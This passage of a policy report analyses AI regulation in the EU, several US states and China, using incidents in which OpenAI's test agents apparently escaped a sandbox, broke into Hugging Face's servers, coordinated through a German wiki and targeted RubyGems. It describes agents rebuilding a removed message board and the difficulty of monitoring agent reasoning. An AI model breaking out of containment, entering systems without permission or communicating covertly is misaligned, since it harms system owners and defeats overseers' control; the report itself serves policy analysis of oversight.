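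The Code fills part of this gap. According to The Next Web, it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Hugging Face breach falls in the five-day category. If the period began with the attack on 11 July, it would have ended on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Counting from 20 July makes more sense and gives a deadline of 25 July.

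OpenAI seems to have met the requirement. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission before their incidents became public, which for OpenAI would mean 20 or 21 July. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that the company notified the AI Office of the breach, but neither article gives the date of a formal report or makes clear whether the early briefing counted as one.

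The reporting duty therefore worked roughly as intended, but only because Hugging Face had noticed the intruders. OpenAI says it learned of the problem from Hugging Face's disclosure. The reporting deadline starts when the provider finds out about an incident, so it has no effect if the provider never does.

Two earlier incidents support this. In one, between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's took over DseWiki, a little-used German website for software developers, and used it to store results and leave each other messages. Four independent researchers traced 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable damage, so it is unclear which of the Code's deadlines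 applied, if any did.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. On 7 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that OpenAI had sent an incident report. Reuters (*OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*), ABC Color and The Next Web took him to mean the wiki incident. Eleven days later Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier does not name the incident in ABC Color's quotations, so he could have meant the report on Hugging Face, but he was answering questions about the wiki, so that is the more natural reading. He declined to say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI avoided "undue delay".

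The other case concerns RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. This is easy to do under the law, because the company itself first decides whether its incident is serious.

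Data protection law relies less on the company's view of how bad the outcome was. Under EU and UK rules, an organisation that suffers a personal data breach generally has to report it unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. HSF Kramer explains that this applies even when there is no human attacker. But the duty falls on the organisation that held the data, so it could require a report from Hugging Face, which had already come forward, but not from OpenAI.

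Arnold and Llerena, writing about similar definitions in American state laws, object that companies must establish whether an incident caused harm or revealed a greater risk before they have to report it, when officials often need a report to find this out. They would have companies report any unexpected event that reveals advanced capabilities in a dangerous field or shows that safeguards have failed. That would clearly cover the Hugging Face breach, and probably the wiki and RubyGems incidents as well. Officials would also receive many more reports, most of them about minor events. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena propose short initial notices, longer deadlines for less urgent events and periodic reports on unreleased models.

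OpenAI has taken some steps in this direction voluntarily. In mid-September it disclosed further cases in which its models had taken unexpected actions, and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster, which it can change at any time because the framework is voluntary.

### What a ban on unauthorised access would have changed

A behavioural rule of the kind Russell proposes might forbid a provider's model to enter a computer system without the owner's permission. If EU law had also contained such a rule in July 2026, the agents would plainly have broken it. But if the rule had been part of the AI Act, OpenAI could have invoked the Act's exemption for testing, as it can for the reporting duty. The rule would have helped only if it also covered tests.

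If a rule penalising unauthorised entry had applied, its effect on prevention would probably have been modest, because OpenAI already wanted to contain its agents and had built a sandbox to do so. The threat of a fine might have made OpenAI more cautious, for example by leading it to stop the test when the message board reappeared. The rule might have done more at Anthropic, where the fault was a configuration error that a careful check could find. Anthropic checked only after the news from OpenAI, and a penalty for each unauthorised entry would have given it a strong reason to check earlier.

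Such a penalty could also backfire. A developer could most reliably avoid it by running fewer tests of its models' hacking abilities, and criminals might then be the first to discover those abilities. Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger in reporting duties that apply only when a company carries out a risk assessment. Unless the law sets a minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to skip it or do it badly. So a ban on unauthorised access would work better alongside a duty to test than in place of one.

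A burden of proof on OpenAI would have taken effect earlier. If the company had needed to show an outsider that its agents could not get out, it would have had to explain why they had rebuilt the message board two days after it was removed. In September 2026 OpenAI itself called for safety cases before frontier training runs. This would bring scrutiny forward to a stage that the EU's duties may not reach, long before anyone tests a model's hacking skills. But a safety case works only if somebody competent challenges its argument, as the Nimrod showed.

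A ban does not directly improve detection. OpenAI's monitoring included reading the agents' written reasoning, in which some of them seem to have recognised that their actions were illegitimate. According to Küsters, the difficulty was picking out such passages from millions of records. If 50 records out of five million described an attack on an outside system, an automatic monitor that caught 95 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would raise about 48 true alarms and 50,000 false ones. A company could run this monitor, describe it accurately in its safety framework and still miss the attack. OpenAI's first useful clues came from data about its infrastructure rather than from the agents' reasoning.

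One advantage of the ban is that the victim can see the breach. Hugging Face could tell that an intruder was on its servers without access to OpenAI's files, whereas it would have needed those files to judge OpenAI's risk assessment. However, it could not tell whose agents were responsible. To enforce a ban, a regulator would need developers to keep records that link an agent's actions to the company running it, and a duty to keep records is a process obligation.

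The largest difference would be in punishment, because computer-crime law generally requires intent. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise intentional access without right, and the main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also punishes intentional access. OpenAI says it neither instructed nor foresaw the attack, and Hugging Face's chief executive said publicly that he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Intent does not require malice, and a security tester who knowingly enters the wrong company's network may commit an offence even with good motives. But a prosecutor would still have to find a person who intended the access.

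The directive also covers companies whose poor supervision allows someone under their authority to commit the offence for their benefit, but an AI agent is not a person in law and so does not count as "someone". Hugging Face could perhaps sue for negligence, using the message board as evidence that OpenAI should have known better. Winning would compensate Hugging Face but would not establish any rule about how developers must contain their models.

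A behavioural rule could be written without an intent requirement. The regulator would then have to prove only that the model entered the system and that the owner had not agreed, and both facts were public by 21 July. Under the existing duties, it has to show that the Act covers the test and then that OpenAI's assessment or safeguards were inadequate, which takes much longer. The advantage would be smaller if the legislature added the rule to the current AI Act, because the Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach. The Commission would still have to show that OpenAI had been careless, though not that it had skipped any particular step.

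### The powers in force since August

The Commission gained several powers on 2 August 2026, including the power to fine providers. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) calls these powers significant. The table shows how the Commission might use each one in a case like this.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Possible use after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Ask for the risk assessment, the records of the test and an account of what staff knew about the message board. |
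| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it and help from independent experts | Test whether GPT-5.6 Sol tries to leave an isolated environment. |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Require stricter isolation, or take GPT-5.6 Sol off the EU market. |
| 101 | Impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fine the provider for breaching its duties, misleading officials or refusing a required measure. |

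For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. €15 million is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the detailed rules. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand access to the source code, the model's parameters and the servers it runs on, including every level of access the provider's own employees have. Where the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation requires it, the Commission can also tell the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what the officials are doing. This deals with one weakness of the emissions test that Volkswagen cheated, since a provider will find it harder to prepare for a test it cannot watch, although the model may still recognise that it is being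 tested.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is prima facie evidence of a breach. These measures explicitly include preventing a model from reaching the market. A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings.

Article 93 is the point at which a process obligation can turn into a specific constraint. Article 55 says only that a provider must mitigate systemic risks, and two competent engineers could disagree about whether OpenAI's sandbox was good enough. Now imagine that the Commission evaluates GPT-5.6 Sol, finds serious cause for concern and requires the following measure, which is hypothetical:

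*During any test of hacking ability, the provider must run the model only on machines that have no connection to the internet, and must stop every running copy within one hour of discovering an escape.*

The requirement turns the general duty into a prescriptive rule for one company, which leaves the engineers much less to argue about. An inspector can check whether there is a connection and when the copies stopped. If the provider leaves a machine online, it has broken the requirement even if no agent exploits the connection, and Article 101 allows a fine for that alone.

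The Commission could also set a performance standard for the model's behaviour, such as keeping GPT-5.6 Sol off the market until it completes 1,000 trials, run by the AI Office, without trying to leave its environment. By the earlier calculation for red lines, 1,000 trials without an attempt would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the model tries to escape in fewer than about 3 trials in 1,000. A developer that runs 140,000 tests could still expect up to 420 attempts.

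A negotiated version is perhaps more likely. A provider can offer commitments under Article 93, which the Commission can make binding, much as it did when TikTok promised not to bring back its rewards scheme. This is quicker than a contested order, and the provider knows which safeguards its systems can support. But a commitment binds only the company that gave it. If OpenAI promised to test its agents offline, Anthropic could still choose its own arrangements until the Commission dealt with it separately.

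Article 93 does not overcome the exemption either. If the Act does not apply to tests before release, OpenAI could challenge an order on how to run them. Ordering OpenAI to withdraw an unreleased model would also be pointless. The Commission would do better to base its order on GPT-5.6 Sol, or to wait until OpenAI wants to sell the unreleased model and then demand proof that it is safe enough.

### The first requests for information

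Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society organisations wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen, urging them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the system's credibility depended on penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

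She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks. She also wanted it not to neglect biological risks or loss of control just because neither had produced a visible warning. The case for acting early is reasonable, since companies will presumably spend less on a duty that nobody enforces. Acting early also had a political downside. When the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under a different digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

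The AI Office made its first formal move within a month, sending requests for information to AI companies. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal article on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that cannot be the date of the first requests, because Masha Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that a Commission spokesman had already confirmed them. They had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

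The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Most recipients therefore had to explain missing documents. A duty to publish a document is the easiest kind of process obligation to enforce, because an official can check whether the document exists without assessing the model.

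The companies probably had to reply, although this is less clear than it should be. Mätzler says the document was titled "Simple request for information". According to the Mondaq article, a company may ignore a simple request concerning the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. The same article says, however, that a provider of general-purpose models can be fined under Article 101 for ignoring a request. Virkkunen had also said that requests "will become mandatory" in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A company that treated the request as optional would therefore have taken a considerable risk.

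On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Act's Scientific Panel that the safety requests covered three topics, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI might have answered yes to that question in early July, but a provider can answer it truthfully only if it has tested its containment.

She did not name the companies. Euronews reported on 14 October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, that the AI Office had judged the documents they volunteered to be insufficient, and that the Commission was investigating both over the break-ins. Constantin notes that The Next Web had not independently verified Euronews's report. As of mid-October, the Commission had not found a breach of the Act or imposed a sanction in either case.

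Its next step would be to evaluate the models itself, which takes people with unusual skills. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 on the AI safety team and 34 on the regulation and compliance team. The Code's drafters had wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. Pour Demain, a think tank cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has asked for 38 more enforcement posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

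The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may matter as much as the new posts. Hugging Face found the intruders on its own servers, and independent researchers found the agents on the German wiki. The AI Office did not first learn of either problem from a safety framework or a model report.

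## US state laws that bind developers to their own safety frameworks

California requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Each developer decides how much risk to accept, but the state can seek a fine from one that breaks its own framework. Developers also set their own acceptance criteria under the EU's Code, but only signatories have promised to follow them. New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to California's, although New York's legislature first tried to impose stricter requirements.

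### What SB 53 requires

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, reproduces the text in *California SB 53* (2025). The law covers frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. It places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

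A large developer's framework has to describe how the company approaches ten matters. They include how it defines dangerous levels of capability, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The law is concerned only with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

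- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, by a model without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

A chatbot that gives a teenager self-harm instructions therefore falls outside the law.

The law requires few specifics in a framework. A company must describe its approach to outside evaluation, for example, but the law sets no minimum number of tests and no level of risk at which the company must hold a model back. The framework is binding because the company must "comply with" it, so the same statute can create a process obligation for one company and a behavioural rule for another. A company that promises to hold a safety review before each release breaks the law by skipping the review, while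 a company that promises not to release any model that answers more than 1 per cent of requests for help with a nerve agent breaks the law by releasing one that answers 2 per cent.

Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model. Large developers must include in the report summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

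SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. It makes an exception for good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, but this exception does not cover failure to comply with the framework itself.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow, and theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if it causes death or injury. The other qualifying incidents are actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

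KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation the company was running. The second claim is doubtful because the exclusion covers deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills rather than deception. But since the breach injured nobody, a duty to report it would depend on proof that the agents had deceived OpenAI and had shown a higher risk of catastrophe by doing so.

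Only the attorney general can sue for a breach, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Even the smallest company that counts as "large" takes in that much revenue in less than 18 hours. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so one that failed to report an incident would break the law without risking this fine.

### Bills that would have barred dangerous releases

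SB 1047, a Californian bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required risk assessments and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In the part of his veto message that KQED quotes, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". He then convened a working group on frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and signed SB 53 in 2025.

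SB 53 also covers only the largest models, so that objection cannot fully explain why Newsom signed one bill and not the other. According to KQED, he signed SB 53 only after legislators softened it to overcome industry opposition. Wiener still considers the law strong, and told KQED that he had worked hard to produce a meaningful bill that the governor would sign.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to WSHU (2025), the bill would have barred developers from deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, describes the ban as applying when the developer determines that its model poses such a risk, but the wording WSHU quotes does not include that condition.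 Under MultiState's reading, a company could have avoided the ban by judging its own model safe, whereas under the quoted wording a court could have overruled that judgement.

The bans in SB 1047 and the RAISE Act concerned a level of risk rather than any particular output, so they were not behavioural rules in the strict sense. A court would have had to decide what was "unreasonable", and a developer could not have been sure of its decision before release. That uncertainty is a serious objection, given how unreliable tests of dangerous capabilities are. But the state would have set the standard, so a company could not have lowered it by writing a lax framework.

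Industry lobbyists pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to remove New York's ban, and WSHU reports that she agreed. AI companies had urged her to bring the bill closer to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Her opening proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word. City & State New York (2025) reports that legislators at first could not accept a bill weakened this much, but eventually won some changes. For example, her proposal had dropped the duty to report security incidents, but the deal she signed on 19 December 2025 included incident reporting.

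The legislature then had to pass the agreed amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The table takes the reporting deadlines and original scope from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and the final scope from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The original penalties come from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and the final ones from Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

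| | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act after the amendments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Duty to have a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
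| Large developers defined by | Spending on computing power | Revenue | Revenue |

Companies that operate in both states have good reason to want the same definitions and deadlines in each. But this does not explain why the ban had to be removed, because a company that did not release unreasonably dangerous models anywhere would have complied with both laws.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had its first public test in February 2026, five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes the release as the first that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which contains the company's safety commitments. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out.

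The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the rating required safeguards that OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. Nolan (2026) explained in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that these safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. They concern large-scale use of the model inside OpenAI rather than misuse by customers.

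OpenAI had already written in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every model rated High for cyber capability needed the safeguards when used internally. It said it had meant that they were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

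Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The blogger thezvi agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* and added that, even on OpenAI's own reading, the company should have been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, where it treated the model as High because it could not rule that level out. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. OpenAI was inconsistent, but it broke the law only if its framework required the same caution about autonomy.

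If the safeguards were required, OpenAI could hardly claim to have had them. It monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for the safeguards report that such a deployment would need.

SB 53 contains no rule for interpreting ambiguous wording in a developer's framework. A court could borrow the contract law principle that an unclear term is interpreted against the party that wrote it. This would suit safety frameworks because the public has no say in drafting them. It would also give companies a reason to write clearly, though they could also respond by promising less.

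It is also unclear whether OpenAI's note only clarified the framework or changed what it required. If it changed the requirements, OpenAI had to publish a modified version with a justification within 30 days, and the old wording presumably still applied at launch. The good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance, but it would not excuse a failure to comply.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. As of early October 2026, no public action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed.

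The complaint came up again in July after the Hugging Face breach, when Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, argued that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). The breach makes it harder for OpenAI to deny that its later models are autonomous, but it is not evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

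Johnston also thought the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But he accepted that the wording left room for dispute. The threshold refers to previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws the agents exploited may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating. When the company itself brought up the Critical level in August, over its forthcoming model Astra, it paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026). The framework can therefore restrain OpenAI when OpenAI decides it applies, but the attorney general has yet to show that the state can enforce it against the company's own interpretation.

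### What happens when a company loosens its framework

Ambiguity in a promise matters less if the company can rewrite the promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to its models' capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

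A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company may leave the field to less careful ones. SB 53 does not require a developer to convince the state of this. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need permission or advance notice, and it may lower its safeguards. Fear of falling behind competitors would probably be enough of a justification.

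Even this duty may not have applied to Anthropic's policy. In December 2025 the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53, and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If a court accepts that distinction, Anthropic is legally bound only by the compliance framework, and can remove a pledge from the Responsible Scaling Policy without giving the state a reason. The ban on misleading statements would still cover both documents, because it applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

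The text also does not settle which version of a framework binds a company during the 30-day period. Suppose a company deletes a testing requirement on 1 March, releases a model without the tests on 5 March and publishes the new framework on 30 March. The company would say it had complied with the version in force on 5 March. The attorney general could reply that the public could see only the old version that day, and that the law requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes. The attorney general's reading is better, since otherwise nobody could rely on a published framework.

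KQED reports that, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned promises to pause. SB 53 may add to the pressure on companies to weaken their promises. thezvi complains that the law would punish OpenAI for making good commitments and admitting that it had not met them, while a company that promised little would be at less risk. He also thinks that fines in the millions would not delay a release by even a day. If he is right about the fines, they are also too small to give companies much reason to weaken their frameworks, and commercial pressure probably matters more.

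A minimum requirement in the statute would limit how far a company could weaken its own safety framework. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would still be a process obligation, but developers could not remove it from their frameworks. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the proposal, though that does not make it a bad one. The company was already paying for stronger security, which had taken "substantial engineering work" according to Fortune, and a legal duty would impose similar costs on its competitors.

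### Numbers in a framework

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took an unusual approach in the risk management framework it published in August 2025. Its criteria for releasing a model included two limits on behaviour. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure. These are performance standards, except that the company wrote them for itself.

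Such a number probably becomes enforceable once it appears in a framework under SB 53. The law penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and does not distinguish between promises about procedures and promises about results. Suppose xAI released a model that had answered 12 of 200 restricted queries, or 6 per cent. The attorney general would only have to compare that figure with the 5 per cent limit, without proving harm or carelessness. This is much simpler than working out what OpenAI meant by its safeguards for internal use.

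xAI might argue that honesty has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, which is all that a framework under SB 53 has to cover. The argument would be weak, because xAI adopted the honesty test to address loss of control, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading control.

The number binds xAI only while the framework includes it. xAI wrote the August 2025 version before SB 53 took effect, so a case about a later model would depend on the version in force when xAI released that model. xAI could replace a limit of 1 in 20 with 1 in 5 by publishing the change and a justification. It could also keep the number but describe it as a target, which would make a breach harder to prove.

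Small samples and training to the test are problems here too. If the company keeps its restricted queries secret, outsiders cannot repeat the test. A limit may also be easy to meet, since a model that lies in 49 of 100 test cases satisfies xAI's standard for honesty.

The Midas Project argues that the company, now called SpaceXAI, may have broken California law by failing to publish required transparency information, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77*. The state could check this without interpreting a framework or testing a model.

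### What an auditor measures against

SB 53 protects employees who report breaches but does not provide for regular inspections of a developer's records. California's working group had recommended independent assessment, and New York's RAISE Act as introduced would have required outside audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither state's final law requires outside audits.

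Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law and the first to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Parts of the law take effect in January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing audit results (legislative summary, LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

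Under Illinois's SB 315, the auditor checks a company against the company's own framework and has no outside standard for how much risk is acceptable. The law firm Akerman loosely compares SB 315 with federal securities law, because Illinois requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge whether a model is good or bad. Financial auditors, however, check a company's accounts against accounting standards that other people wrote.

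If such an auditor had examined OpenAI just after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, it could have used internal records to establish which safeguards were in place and how strong the evidence on autonomy was. It would also have had to decide what the disputed wording meant, which might have exposed the ambiguity before the next release. But if OpenAI had deleted the promise a month earlier, the auditor would have had no breach of it to find. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may also hesitate to read an unclear promise strictly.

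In September 2026, California considered two bills on the people who check AI developers, SB 813 and AB 1405, which took different approaches in their 2025 texts. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. That would make it harder for a developer to hire a lenient auditor, but auditors would still need a standard from another source to audit against.

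SB 813 would have let private certifiers, rather than developers, decide what level of risk from AI models was acceptable. The attorney general would have approved the certifiers, and each would have had to present a plan for ensuring that developers reduced risk to that level. A developer with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. Certifiers might have competed for developers' business by setting lenient standards, so the result would have depended on how strictly the attorney general reviewed their plans.

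Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have introduced a bill in Congress that is closer to the existing state laws, the FRONTIER Act. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi describes it as essentially a federal version of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If that is right, developers nationwide would have to publish safety frameworks but would still decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

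## China's pass marks for what a model says

American state laws let each developer decide how much risk to accept. In China, official documents list the kinds of answer a chatbot may not give and set a pass mark. Under the current national standard, at least 90 per cent of a model's answers in a test must be free of all 31 listed "safety risks". This is the fullest attempt so far to set testable rules for what general-purpose models say. Many of the risks are political, and the test serves a system of censorship, but a government with other aims could use the same method with a different list.

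### From forbidden content to a score

The legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven Chinese central government bodies issued in July 2023. The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so they would not cover an internal test of an unreleased model like the one in the Hugging Face breach.

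Article 4 puts providers under an obligation of result to keep out content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity, and not to endanger anyone's physical or psychological well-being. On discrimination and accuracy, they have only an obligation of means, which is to take "effective measures". Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, which leaves it little room to blame the user. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. If the provider refuses to make corrections, or the case is serious, the authorities can suspend the service.

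Read literally, Article 4 makes a single subversive answer a breach, and no language model developer could promise to avoid that. In February 2024, TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, set a workable failure rate in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document usually called TC260-003. Since November 2025, a national standard has covered the same subject, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

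The standard is only recommended. But Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, thought it might become binding in practice because companies use it to prepare the documents they need for permission to launch. Bit Wise wrote this in *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, an analysis of the 2024 draft.

### Thirty-one risks and three sets of questions

The 31 risks fall into five groups:

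- eight violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, and false and harmful information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and endangering someone's physical or mental health
- two failings in sensitive services such as medical information: gross inaccuracy, and answers that are of no help to the user

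The company writes three banks of test questions and should update them at least once a month. It then draws a random sample from each.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 per cent of answers contain none of the risks. |
| Questions the model should refuse, covering the political and discrimination risks | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95 per cent. |
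| Questions the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and health | 500 | 300 | The model refuses no more than 5 per cent. |

The numbers are the same in both documents, but their legal weight differs. In TC260-003 the pass marks are mandatory and the sizes of the banks are recommendations. In the 2025 standard only the 90 per cent mark is a requirement in the main text. The other figures are in an appendix of reference methods, and the main text requires the model to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others.

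The bank of questions that the model should answer prevents a company from passing by training its model to refuse anything that mentions Chinese politics. A model that refuses everything scores 100 per cent on the questions it should refuse but fails this test, so the developer has to teach it which questions to answer. A question about the geography of Tibet might belong in this bank, while a request for a speech in favour of Tibetan independence would belong among the questions to refuse.

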